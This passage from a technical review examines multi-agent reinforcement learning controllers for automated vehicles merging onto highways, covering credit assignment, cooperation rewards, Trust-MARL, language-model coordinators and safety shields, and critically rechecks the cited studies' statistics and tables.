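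The researchers ran few tests of each controller. They used three random seeds for 30 episodes, which probably means 90 runs in total, because 30 runs could not produce a collision rate of 0.01. By the 3/n rule, no collisions in 90 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A drop from 0.16 to 0 means about 14 fewer crashes, which is very unlikely to be chance. The difference between T = 6 and T = 7 is only about three crashes and could easily be chance. Any single result from T = 10 to T = 14 could also easily be chance, but the return of collisions across that range is more convincing.

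The published results also give two different average speeds for the supervised controller in easy traffic, 27.72 m/s in the table comparing horizons and 25.72 m/s in the table comparing methods. MAPPO averaged 25.70 m/s in the same setting, also without collisions. Depending on which figure is right, the supervised controller was either about 2 m/s faster than MAPPO or practically no faster.

These tables don't include the number of ramp vehicles that finished merging. A vehicle that starts at the beginning of the ramp and averages 20 m/s covers 400 metres in a 20-second episode, which leaves it 20 metres short of the end of the merge lane. It might not have merged by then, but the run would still count as collision-free.

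### Conditions that favour the supervisor

The supervisor uses the same driver formulas as the simulator, so its predictions would be less reliable with real drivers. The results for long horizons suggest that it performs poorly when its predictions are wrong. Lubars and colleagues offer some evidence that a safety check can still work when its driver model is inaccurate. Their planner also supervised a learned policy, using a simpler driver model than the simulator's, and the combination did not crash in 4,000 runs in any kind of traffic the policy had trained on. In unfamiliar traffic, it crashed in at most 0.175 percent of runs.

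Human drivers on the ramp raise a related problem, because MOBIL ignores the approaching end of the lane. *Multi-agent Path Finding for Mixed Autonomy Traffic Coordination* (2024) describes a modified version of the same simulator in which a human driver's chance of merging depends on how much of the lane is left. Nearby CAVs have to allow for a merge whose likelihood changes along the lane, and a supervisor that predicts with MOBIL alone would misjudge its timing.

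The CAVs also receive exact positions and speeds. Shi and colleagues point out that the effects of one wrong observation can spread through a cooperating group. In their example, a CAV misjudges another vehicle's position and slows down to yield when it should have kept going. The CAV behind did not encounter that behaviour in training, so its response becomes unpredictable. A shared policy could make this worse, because every CAV has learned to respond to neighbours that act as it would. Chen and colleagues name better models of human drivers and a simulator based on real traffic data as the next steps.

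## Training many vehicles to cooperate

Chen and colleagues trained up to six CAVs together. Training several CAVs at once creates two problems that training one does not. The traffic around each CAV changes as the others learn, and researchers cannot tell from a good group result alone which CAV produced it. They also have to decide how much a CAV should give up for the vehicles around it.

### Traffic that changes as the other vehicles learn

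Suppose a CAV on the ramp is learning whether to merge in front of a mainline CAV. Merging gives it a reward of 1 if the mainline CAV yields and −1 otherwise. Early in training, the mainline CAV yields 90 percent of the time, so the average reward for merging is 0.8. Later, the mainline CAV learns that it scores better by holding its speed, and it yields only 30 percent of the time. The average reward for merging is now −0.4, although the road and the reward rule are the same. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

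Many learning methods store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, which can hide the change. If half the samples come from before the change and half from after, the ramp CAV estimates the value of merging at 0.2 and keeps merging when it should wait.

In independent learning, the simplest approach, each CAV treats all the others as part of its environment. The review *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (Hua, Qi and colleagues, 2023) notes that this approach has difficulty because the other vehicles' strategies keep changing and each CAV sees only part of the traffic.

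Training the CAVs in turn reduces the problem. In *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) trained one CAV at a time while the policies of the others stayed frozen. They then copied the updated policy to every CAV and moved on to the next learner, so the other CAVs behaved consistently between updates. In a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Cooperative Planning and Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles' On-ramp Merging*, Zhang (2024) considers this kind of sequential training inefficient.

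### Finding out which vehicle helped

Suppose three CAVs share one reward. CAV A opens a gap for a merging vehicle, which earns the group 3 points. CAV B brakes for no reason, which loses the group 1 point, and CAV C does nothing that affects the reward. All three receive the same reward of 2, so B is rewarded for braking as much as A is for opening the gap. This is an example of the credit assignment problem. The difference between their actions becomes clear over many steps, but learning is slow until then. Zhang also warns of "lazy agents", vehicles that learn to contribute little because their teammates earn the reward anyway.

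Chen and colleagues' local reward narrows the problem by leaving out distant vehicles. A method called COMA (counterfactual multi-agent) goes further and estimates each vehicle's contribution. Its critic estimates the group's return for any combination of actions. For each CAV, the method holds the other vehicles' actions fixed and calculates

contribution = group return with the chosen action − average group return over the CAV's own options

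The average weights each option by how often the policy chooses it. Suppose each CAV was equally likely to act as it did or to hold its speed. If B had held its speed, the group would have scored 3, so the average over B's options is 2.5 and B's contribution is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. Without A's gap, the group would have scored −1, so the average over A's options is 0.5 and A's contribution is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. C's contribution is zero. Training now discourages B's braking even though the group did well.

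### Centralised training with decentralised execution

COMA's critic requires every CAV's actions as input, which a simulator can easily supply. The critic is used only during training, so each CAV can then drive with its policy alone, using only its own observations. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution.

It also reduces non-stationarity. In the earlier example, a critic that receives the mainline CAV's action can learn that merging is worth 1 when that CAV yields and −1 when it does not. These values stay correct however often the mainline CAV yields, so the critic doesn't have to relearn them when that frequency changes, although the ramp CAV's policy still has to adapt. Human drivers still add uncertainty because the critic cannot observe their intentions.

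A central critic becomes harder to train as the number of vehicles grows. In Zhang's tests with three CAVs, each policy network received 15 numbers and one of the central critics received 45. With 20 CAVs, the same critic design would need 300 numbers, and it would have to be retrained from scratch if another vehicle arrived. Zhang suggests attention networks, which can handle a varying number of vehicles. Liu, Cai and colleagues use such networks in their controller for lane closures, along with a reward that accounts for the worst case.

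Four families of methods use centralised training in different ways:

| Method | What the central part estimates | Usual actions | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | The value of everyone's actions, with a separate critic for each vehicle | Continuous, such as an exact acceleration | Reuses old experience |
| MAPPO | The value of the traffic situation | Discrete or continuous | Uses recent experience, then discards it |
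| MASAC | The value of everyone's actions, plus a bonus for varied behaviour | Usually continuous | Reuses old experience |
| Value decomposition | A group value built from one value per vehicle | Discrete, such as "change lane left" | Reuses old experience |

MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) learns a policy that always gives the same action in the same situation, so it needs random noise during training to discover alternatives. MASAC (multi-agent soft actor-critic) learns a probability distribution over actions and adds the distribution's entropy to the reward, so the policy keeps trying different actions unless one is clearly better.

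MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) limits how far each update can move the policy. With a typical limit of 20 percent, raising an action's probability from 0.20 improves the training objective only until the probability reaches 0.24. Small policy changes also make the traffic more predictable for the other learners. MAPPO trains on fresh data, which contain little outdated behaviour, but it needs more simulation than methods that can keep reusing old steps.

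Value decomposition deals directly with credit. In its simplest form, the group's value is the sum of the vehicles' values:

Q_group = Q_A + Q_B + Q_C

After enough varied experience, the three values in the earlier example would settle near 3, −1 and 0. QMIX, a more flexible version, replaces the sum with a small neural network. The network can combine the values in complicated ways, but raising one vehicle's value can never lower the group's. So when each CAV chooses its own highest-valued action, the group's value is also as high as possible.

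This condition doesn't always suit a merge. Suppose a ramp CAV and a mainline CAV choose at the same moment, with these results for the group:

| | Ramp CAV merges | Ramp CAV waits |
|---|---|---|
| Mainline CAV yields | 10 | −1 |
| Mainline CAV holds speed | −10 | 0 |

The ramp CAV does better to merge in the first row and wait in the second. QMIX must rank the ramp CAV's actions the same way in both rows, so it cannot represent this table exactly. The difficulty is smaller when vehicles act in sequence, because the ramp CAV can see that the mainline CAV has slowed and then rank merging first.

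### Comparisons on the same task

Pan and colleagues compared MADDPG, MAPPO, MASAC and MAA2C on one simulated merge, with the same observations and reward. They trained each method ten times. MASAC earned the highest reward, so they chose it for Trust-MARL, the controller described below, although a higher training reward does not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

Its single-agent relative did far worse in another test. Yao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Comparison of Deep RL Algorithms for Mixed Traffic Cooperative Lane-Changing*, compared four single-agent methods on a 150-metre, two-lane road. One learner controlled the vehicle changing lanes, together with the vehicles ahead of and behind the gap if those were CAVs. PPO, the single-agent basis of MAPPO, did best overall. SAC, the basis of MASAC, never settled on a working policy in 5,000 episodes. The researchers scored each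 method from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best:

| Method | Speed of lane change | Safety | Comfort | Fuel and emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.968 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TD3 | 1 | 0.866 | 0.668 | 0.85 |
| DDPG | 0.993 | 0.974 | 0 | 0.98 |
| SAC | 0 | 0 | 0.392 | 0 |

DDPG is the basis of MADDPG, and TD3 is a modified version of DDPG. Yao and colleagues write that PPO, TD3 and DDPG all avoided crashes in the end. But the safety score comes from the crash rate over the last 1,000 episodes, so TD3 and DDPG must still have crashed sometimes. SAC's failure is consistent with MASAC's success because the tasks and settings differed, but the two results show that an algorithm's name is a poor guide to its performance at a merge.

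Zhang tested value decomposition in highway-env with three CAVs and three to nine human-driven vehicles. The new controller adds two components to QMIX. One is an action mask that simulates each action one second ahead and blocks those that bring the TTC too low. The other bases the training target on rewards over many steps as well as the next one. The table gives the number of CAVs that crashed per run, over 40 runs at each density:

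| Method | 3 human drivers | 6 human drivers | 9 human drivers | Speed with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 18.5 m/s |
| COMA | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 13.4 m/s |
| QMIX | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 18.6 m/s |
| QMIX with both additions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.7 m/s |

The first three methods had no mask, so their results are the fairest test of credit assignment. They differ by at most about four crashed CAVs in 40 runs, which could easily be chance. Vehicles trained with COMA also drove much more slowly than the others. These results are not clear evidence that better credit assignment prevented crashes.

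The mask, which blocks dangerous actions, made a larger difference. In checks throughout training, plain QMIX averaged 0.26 crashed CAVs per run. Adding the mask reduced this to 0.12, and adding the longer-term target reduced it to 0.07, so the mask accounted for about three quarters of the improvement. The zeros in the table are encouraging, but 40 runs without a crash are compatible with crashes in up to 7 percent of runs.

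MAPPO's ranking also varies between studies. In *A Cascading Cooperative Multi-agent Framework for On-ramp Merging Control*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that MAPPO had a lower collision rate than MAACKTR in heavy traffic (0.19 versus 0.26). In Chen and colleagues' study, MAACKTR had the lower rate in hard traffic. Both teams used highway-env and gave the two methods a global reward.

### How much weight to give other vehicles

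Chen and colleagues' local reward counts a CAV and its neighbours equally. A more flexible formula lets researchers choose how much weight the neighbours get:

R = (1 − λ)·R_self + λ·R_coop

Here R_self is the CAV's own reward, R_coop is the average reward of its neighbours, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a mainline CAV has one neighbour, a car on the ramp. Yielding costs the CAV 1 point and saves the ramp car 3 points:

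| Action | R_self | R_coop | R when λ = 0.1 | R when λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | −3 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Yield | −1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |

The CAV holds its speed when λ is 0.1 and yields when λ is 0.5. The two actions are equally good at λ = 0.25. If the CAV has a second neighbour that the decision doesn't affect, holding speed lowers the average by only 1.5, and the CAV yields only when λ exceeds 0.4.

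A high λ creates the opposite problem. At λ = 1 the CAV gives no weight to its own losses, so it would brake and lose 10 points to save a neighbour 1 point.

Psychologists describe the same trade-off between people as social value orientation. *RACE-SM* (2024), a paper on merging, traces the idea to a ring-shaped scale by Griesinger and colleagues, on which an angle φ represents a person's attitude. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, use the angle to set a CAV's reward:

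R = cos φ · (own reward) + sin φ · (others' reward)

An angle of 0° is purely selfish and 90° is purely altruistic. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which action is best, so each angle corresponds to a value of λ. An angle of 45° matches λ = 0.5, and the CAV in the example would start to yield at about 18°. However, Toghi and colleagues add up the other vehicles' rewards instead of averaging them, so those rewards count for more in dense traffic.

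They also distinguish cooperation, which is altruism towards other CAVs, from sympathy, which is altruism towards human drivers. CAVs that share a policy can be expected to help in return, but a human driver may never do so. The sympathy reward rises with the speed of nearby human-driven vehicles, with closer ones counting more, and the CAVs receive a bonus when the merging vehicle enters the highway.

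*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) argues that a controller should not count on people to cooperate, because many show little concern for others. In Toghi and colleagues' simulation, each human driver's politeness factor in MOBIL comes from a measured distribution of people's social value orientation. The CAVs don't know these values and have to learn from experience how drivers respond.

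After 15,000 training episodes, the team ran 2,000 test episodes with a wider range of starting positions. They report that altruistic CAVs enabled more successful merges than selfish ones and improved traffic flow and safety. Toghi and colleagues also found that too much altruism makes traffic flow worse. *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) likewise places the best angle between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

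The test favours altruism by design, because Toghi and colleagues arranged the traffic so that the merging vehicle needed help from all the CAVs. They avoided episodes in which it could merge easily or no help was possible. The benefit would be smaller in ordinary traffic, where many vehicles merge without help.

### Trust-MARL: cooperating with vehicles that help

A fixed λ treats a driver who makes room the same as one who closes the gap. In Pan and colleagues' Trust-MARL, λ depends on how a neighbour has behaved. Each CAV keeps a trust score T between 0 and 1 for every nearby vehicle, starting at 0.5. After each interaction it calculates

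new T = 0.4 × old T + 0.6 × δ

where δ is 1 if the neighbour's action helped the CAV towards its goal and 0 if it did not. Trust then sets the cooperation factor:

λ = (T − 0.4) / 0.6, or 0 if T is below 0.4

For one neighbour, the scores could develop like this:

| Neighbour's action | Trust | λ |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Helps | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Helps again | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Does not help | 0.37 | 0 |
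| Helps | 0.75 | 0.58 |

In the earlier example, yielding required λ above 0.25, so the CAV would hold its speed at first and yield after one helpful action.

Pan and colleagues intend trust to reflect long-term behaviour as well as recent actions, but with these settings it depends mostly on the latest action. One unhelpful action reduces λ to zero however often the neighbour has helped before, since even a trust of 1 would fall to 0.4. After one helpful action, trust is at least 0.6 and λ is at least 0.33. An aggressive driver could therefore win a CAV's cooperation with a single helpful move. Pan and colleagues list this kind of deception as a problem for future work.

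A vehicle waiting on the ramp, by contrast, can do little to help a mainline CAV, so the CAV may rate it as unhelpful and give it no weight, even though it most needs a gap. The formula also calculates one λ for each CAV from its trust in a single neighbour, without specifying which neighbour to use when there are several.

The cooperative part of the reward, R_coop, is an average of the neighbours' own rewards, weighted by trust. Each vehicle's own reward is

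R_self = −(1 if the vehicle ahead is closer than 4 m) − |jerk| − |speed − 30 m/s|

This reward puts very little weight on safety. A CAV travelling at 20 m/s loses 10 points per step for being slow but at most 1 point for being dangerously close. If it can gain 2 m/s by closing to within 3 metres of the vehicle ahead, its reward rises by 1 point, leaving jerk out of the calculation. The formula has no separate penalty for a collision.

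For lane changes, trust also determines which of two games the CAV plays with the vehicle that would end up behind it. Each game is a table of payoffs for every combination of the two vehicles' choices. The CAV can change lanes or stay, and the other vehicle can accelerate, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. In the payoffs, efficiency and comfort are weighted 0.3 each, and two measures of lane-changing efficiency 0.2 each.

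If trust is at least 0.4, the game is cooperative, and the two vehicles agree on actions that maximise a joint payoff. Below 0.4, the game is non-cooperative, and the CAV has to estimate how the other vehicle will respond. Suppose a lane change is worth 4 points if the follower slows down and −10 if it accelerates. If the two agree that the follower will slow down, the CAV changes lanes. If the CAV instead estimates a 70 percent chance that the follower will slow down, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2, so the CAV should stay in its lane if staying is worth zero.

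With these settings, trust ends up above 0.4 after any helpful action and below it after any unhelpful one, so the latest action alone determines which game the CAV plays. Pan and colleagues add that a cooperative game requires the other vehicle to reply to an invitation from the CAV. Human-driven vehicles cannot reply, so the CAV always plays a non-cooperative game with them, even if it trusts the driver. In the description of that game, the CAV maximises its own expected payoff, but the published formula applies the probabilities to the follower's payoffs and adds the CAV's own payoffs unweighted.

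### Trust-MARL's results

Pan and colleagues tested Trust-MARL in SUMO on a 10-kilometre, two-lane highway with one ramp. Each CAV observed traffic within 100 metres and, unlike Chen and colleagues' CAVs, used a neural network with memory. The researchers started training with CAVs only, at 300 vehicles an hour, then added human drivers and raised demand in stages, and finished with random mixtures of both.

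The tests covered demands of 300, 600 and 900 vehicles an hour and penetration rates of 0, 30, 70 and 100 percent. These are the results at the highest demand with only CAVs on the road:

| Controller | Merges with a collision | Average travel time | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 5.2% | 780 s | 1.5 m/s³ |
| Learning without cooperation | 4% | In between | In between |
| Trust and game theory without learning | About 3.2% | In between | In between |
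| Trust-MARL | 2.5% | 700 s | 0.8 m/s³ |

Trust-MARL cut jerk by 47 percent compared with fixed rules, in addition to the lower collision rate and 10 percent reduction in travel time described earlier. In another test, the share of connected automated vehicles fell suddenly from 70 to 30 percent. Mainline throughput returned to 90 percent of its earlier level in 410 seconds with Trust-MARL, 610 with trust and game theory alone, 820 with uncooperative learning, and more than 1,000 with fixed rules.

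None of the other controllers is simply Trust-MARL without trust, so the table doesn't show what trust contributes. An ablation test, in which the researchers removed parts of the controller, should have answered that question:

| Version | Collision rate reduction | Travel time reduction | Jerk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theory only | 2.1% | 6.8% | 13.2% |
| Learning only | 1.7% | 5.4% | 11.0% |
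| Learning and game theory | 1.5% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Full Trust-MARL | 1.2% | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The column headings are from the paper, which defines the numbers as reductions relative to fixed rules. By that definition, the full controller was the worst of the four and game theory alone was the best. But the paper's text says the full controller had the strongest gains. It describes the 1.2 percent as a collision rate but the travel time and jerk figures as reductions.

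Neither reading fits the main results. The ablation used high-density traffic. Trust-MARL's lowest collision rate in such traffic in the main comparison was 2.5 percent, so the ablation's 1.2 percent cannot be the same measure. If the ablation figures are reductions, they are far smaller than the 10 percent for travel time and 47 percent for jerk in the main results, although the penetration rate may have been different. The table is not evidence that trust helps until the researchers correct it.

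Pan and colleagues tested Trust-MARL for six hours with changing demand. They report that it carried 10 to 15 percent more vehicles through the bottleneck than the next-best controller in the first 90 minutes and delayed the capacity drop there by about 15 minutes. But they also report that mainline flow collapsed towards zero about 15 minutes earlier than with the other controllers, because the CAVs had used up the available gaps sooner. Their summary still credits Trust-MARL with prolonging stable operation.

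The two statements concern different measuring points, so both could be true. If demand was falling, a controller that served vehicles faster would empty the road sooner, and an early fall in flow would be a good sign. But Pan and colleagues attribute the fall to gaps running out, which suggests an earlier breakdown.

The simulated road also jams too easily. Demand peaked at 1,000 vehicles an hour on the mainline and 250 on the ramp, a combined 625 per lane, which is just over a third of the lowest capacity Asgharzadeh measured at real merges. Gains on this road may not carry over to one that handles the same demand without jamming.

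Traffic without CAVs would provide a useful check. The controllers would have no vehicles to control, so all four results should agree, apart from chance, if the human drivers are the same. A difference would mean that the comparisons had changed the human drivers as well as the controller. The text gives a figure only for the fixed rules, the 10.5 percent collision rate mentioned earlier, so the check is incomplete.

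At the highest demand, replacing every human driver with a rule-following CAV cut the collision rate by 5.3 percentage points, from 10.5 to 5.2 percent. Replacing the rules with Trust-MARL cut it by another 2.7 points, about half as much.

### Language models as coordinators

Some recent controllers use large language models to coordinate vehicles. *AgentsCoMerge* (2024) describes one in which language models interpret text and images of the traffic, plan manoeuvres and exchange messages between vehicles. Zhang and colleagues combine language models with reinforcement learning in a system called CCMA, which works on three levels:

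- A learned policy makes quick decisions for each CAV and avoids dangerous actions.
- A language model that can also read images receives a picture of the road and data on nearby vehicles, then chooses actions for several CAVs at once.
- Another language model revises the reward function as traffic changes, drawing on a database of earlier versions.

In one example, the second level has a merging CAV adjust its speed and a mainline CAV move left to make room. The team trained the language model, a version of the open-source GLM-4v-9B, on about 50,000 samples from simulations on six road maps. A trained reinforcement-learning policy drove the vehicles in those simulations, so the language model learned partly from the kind of controller it is supposed to improve on.

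The researchers compared CCMA with three learned controllers. MAPPO was the strongest of them:

| Traffic | Controller | Successful merges | Merging time | Collision rate | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | MAPPO | 86% | 24 s | 0 | 290 |
| Easy | CCMA | 89% | 21 s | 0 | 292 |
| Medium | MAPPO | 70% | 27 s | 0.04 | 563 |
| Medium | CCMA | 81% | 24 s | 0 | 578 |
| Hard | MAPPO | 64% | 34 s | 0.19 | 810 |
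| Hard | CCMA | 72% | 30 s | 0 | 930 |

CCMA's advantage was small in easy traffic and clearer in hard traffic, where its throughput was 15 percent higher but 28 percent of its merges still failed. If the success and collision rates cover the same attempts, those vehicles never got onto the highway but did not crash. MAPPO also trained with a global reward, which worked poorly in Chen and colleagues' tests in medium and hard traffic, so a better-trained MAPPO might have narrowed the gap.

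Zhang and colleagues also measured success as they added each level:

| Levels in use | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy only | 72% | 65% | 57% |
| With coordination by a language model | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| With revised rewards as well | 89% | 81% | 72% |

The learned policy alone did worse than MAPPO in all three settings. Adding both coordination and revised rewards raised its success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. In easy and hard traffic, the revised rewards contributed more than the coordination. This matters in practice because a system could revise its rewards between training runs, without a language model instructing moving vehicles.

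Direct coordination requires models to respond quickly enough for moving traffic, but Zhang and colleagues do not report their models' response times. The highway-env simulator moves the vehicles only when it receives the next actions, so a slow response does not affect the simulated traffic. On a real highway, a car at 25 m/s would travel 50 metres during a two-second response, half the length of the merge lane in Chen and colleagues' tests.

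## Safety checks and planners around a learned policy

Chen and colleagues' policy was trained with a penalty of 200 for every collision, yet without its supervisor it crashed in 16 percent of runs in hard traffic. A larger penalty can make crashes rarer, but the policy can still choose any dangerous action. Researchers therefore also limit the policy during training, check each action, or use planners to turn decisions into motion. All of these methods rely on assumptions about the surrounding vehicles that human drivers can violate.

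### Why a collision penalty gives no guarantee

As in the earlier reward examples, a collision penalty counts only in proportion to the chance of a collision. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, trained a CAV to join a platoon, a closely spaced group of CAVs. A successful join earns 100 points, a failed one costs 50 and a collision costs 10,000. Suppose the CAV can either attempt a join with collision probability p or accept a certain failure. Leaving out the smaller terms of the reward, attempting the join is the better choice when

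(1 − p) × 100 − p × 10,000 > −50

which holds for any p below about 1.5 percent. At a ramp with 500 merges an hour, a risk of 1 percent per merge would mean five crashes an hour.

The policy also learns from its training traffic which situations are risky, and what it learns can be wrong elsewhere. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trained policies on a simulated roundabout or intersection, then tested each policy on both. With the best of three safety rewards, vehicles collided 0.05 times per kilometre on the map used for training and 0.59 times per kilometre on the other.

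### Constrained learning

Constrained learning separates safety from the reward. The policy maximises expected reward while its expected cost, a second running total for dangerous events, stays below a limit η. The usual method, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), combines the two with an adjustable multiplier μ:

objective = expected reward − μ × (expected cost − η)

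While the cost exceeds the limit, training raises μ, which gives danger more weight. Training lowers μ once the cost is below the limit. Researchers choose an acceptable cost instead of guessing how many points to deduct for a crash.

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a single vehicle entering a highway from a 70-metre merge lane in highway-env. The cost covers collisions, unnecessary manoeuvres and three predicted problems: a collision, a blocked target lane, and reaching the end of the lane without merging. The passenger's risk tolerance and the traffic density together set η between 0 and 0.1.

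The limit still applies to an average. If it applied to the undiscounted number of collisions per run, a limit of 0.01 would permit one crash per 100 runs on average. A policy could also stay within the limit by driving very safely in easy situations and taking large risks in a difficult one. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant that learns a separate multiplier for each situation, so that safe driving in one cannot offset danger in another. These multipliers are learned estimates and can be wrong.

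In Li and colleagues' tests, training became unstable and the average cost rose substantially when the limit η was large. A limit of 0.01 worked best, although the method can allow 0.1 for an aggressive passenger.

### Rule-based checks and predictive controllers

A rule-based check, often called a shield, examines each action just before the vehicle carries it out. Chen and colleagues' supervisor is one example. Li and colleagues use three rules:

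- If a lane change would bring the CAV too close to a vehicle in the target lane, it slows down instead.
- If the CAV has already merged and the policy chooses to steer back towards the ramp, it carries on in its lane.
- If a vehicle alongside is blocking the target lane and the policy chooses to speed up or hold speed, the CAV slows down.

To apply the rules, a predictive controller calculates where the chosen action would take the CAV, and the shield assumes that all other vehicles hold their speed. If a mainline driver accelerated at 1.5 m/s² to close the gap, their vehicle would be almost 7 metres ahead of its predicted position after three seconds.

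Li and colleagues added the components one at a time and tested each version in 400 runs per traffic setting. These are the results for the setting they call high density:

| Version | Successful merges | Runs with a collision | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 94.5% | 1.0% | 0.44 |
| With cost limit | 97.2% | 0.3% | 0.23 |
| With cost limit and shield | 98.3% | 1.0% | 0.02 |
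| With cost limit, shield and longer-term training targets | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.02 |

The shield nearly eliminated the cost, which includes near misses and pointless manoeuvres, but did not clearly reduce collisions. The collision rates correspond to between one and four crashes in 400 runs, too few to rank the versions. The success rate is not independent of the cost, because a run counts as successful only if its total cost stays below 0.5. The density labels are also uncertain, because the published spacing formula puts vehicles further apart in the "high-density" setting than in the "low-density" one.

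After the shield approves or replaces an action, the predictive controller runs again to carry it out. The policy decides twice a second whether to change lanes, speed up or slow down, and the controller calculates the steering and acceleration. It keeps acceleration and braking within half of gravitational acceleration (about 4.9 m/s²) and the steering angle within 22.5 degrees. The controller follows the target lane and speed as closely as those limits allow, but it has no constraint against hitting other vehicles, so collision avoidance depends on the policy and the shield. Li and colleagues suggest adding such a constraint.

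### Control barrier functions

A shield that swaps one action for another can turn a small mistake into hard braking. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. It is a number h that measures the safety margin, for example the distance to the vehicle ahead minus a required clearance. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, define the safe set as all situations in which h is zero or more. The filter then picks the action closest to the policy's choice that keeps the vehicle in that set. In discrete time steps, a common condition is

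h(next step) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the vehicle may use up in one step.

This condition can fail because braking power is limited. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stopped vehicle covers 1.4 metres per step. With α at 0.2, it may hold that speed until 1.4 metres is more than a fifth of the margin, which happens when the margin is about 7 metres. Braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop. It therefore satisfies the condition at every step until no available action does, and then hits the stopped vehicle at about 38 km/h. With α at 0.04, braking would start at 35 metres and the car would stop in time, but the right value depends on speed and braking power.

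Xu and colleagues solve this with a filter that predicts what would happen if every vehicle braked fully along its route until it stopped. The filter applies the same condition to the smallest margin in that prediction. In the example, it first subtracts the 16-metre stopping distance, so braking starts at about 23 metres. If the current situation passes the test, full braking is always permitted at the next step. The filter therefore always has a safe option, a property called recursive feasibility.

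They tested the filter on deliberately undertrained policies, in 60 runs of one simulated minute at the roundabout and the intersection:

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs in which the safety guarantee lapsed | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Barrier, one step ahead | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
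| Replace any unsafe action with full braking | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Barrier, looking ahead to a stop | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The two barrier filters measured distances the same way, so the longer look-ahead explains the difference between them. Every collision under the one-step filter came after a step in which the filter found no permitted action.

The same condition can also serve as a training reward. Xu and Alrifaee penalised actions in proportion to how far they violated the one-step condition, and in their simulated intersection this worked better than penalties based on distance or TTC. In later roundabout and intersection tests, policies trained with the one-step reward collided 0.71 times per kilometre on the map they were trained on, compared with 0.86 for a TTC reward, but 1.61 times per kilometre on an unfamiliar map, compared with 1.27. The reward based on looking ahead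 to a stop produced the much lower rates given earlier, 0.05 and 0.59.

To keep the policies from relying on the filter, Xu and colleagues penalised them for every correction it made. After further training with the filter on, the policies' collision rate with the filter off fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per kilometre. No vehicle crashed during that training.

### Responsibility-sensitive safety

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, sets a minimum following distance from worst-case assumptions:

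safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the follower's speed and u the speed of the vehicle ahead. The follower may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle ahead brakes no harder than B. For two vehicles at 25 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 6 m/s², the result is

12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 52.1 ≈ 45 metres

or a time headway of 1.8 seconds. These are illustrative values, and the choice matters a great deal. If the follower could count on braking at 6 m/s² too, the distance would drop to 17 metres.

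RSS adds rules about who must respond to a dangerous situation. A vehicle that follows them should never cause a crash, but other vehicles can still crash into it. Unlike Xu and colleagues' filter, RSS does not require the other vehicle to communicate or cooperate, but it does require keeping a longer distance.

### Penalty or shield: the platoon-joining study

Yin and colleagues compared a penalty for risky actions with a separate shield, using the same TTC limits for both. Their task was joining a platoon. The lane does not end as it does in a ramp merge, so a CAV that abandons the attempt can keep driving.

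The simulated highway in SUMO has an inner lane reserved for platoons and an outer lane that CAVs and human-driven vehicles share equally. The CAV must move from the outer lane to directly behind a chosen platoon. Every half second it receives 15 numbers about nearby vehicles and either changes lanes or picks one of five accelerations from −2 to 2 m/s². Usually it starts ahead of the platoon's last vehicle, slows to let the platoon pass, changes lanes and speeds up. A conventional controller then closes the remaining gap.

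Besides the points for success, failure and collision, the reward discourages joining less than 10 or more than 20 metres behind the platoon, as well as jerk above 4 m/s³. The risk penalty is 100 points for changing lanes with a TTC below 2 seconds, ahead or behind, and 50 points for a TTC below 1 second while staying in the outer lane. With this penalty, a successful but risky join earns nothing instead of 100 points. In the earlier calculation, this lowers the highest collision risk worth taking from 1.5 to 0.5 percent.

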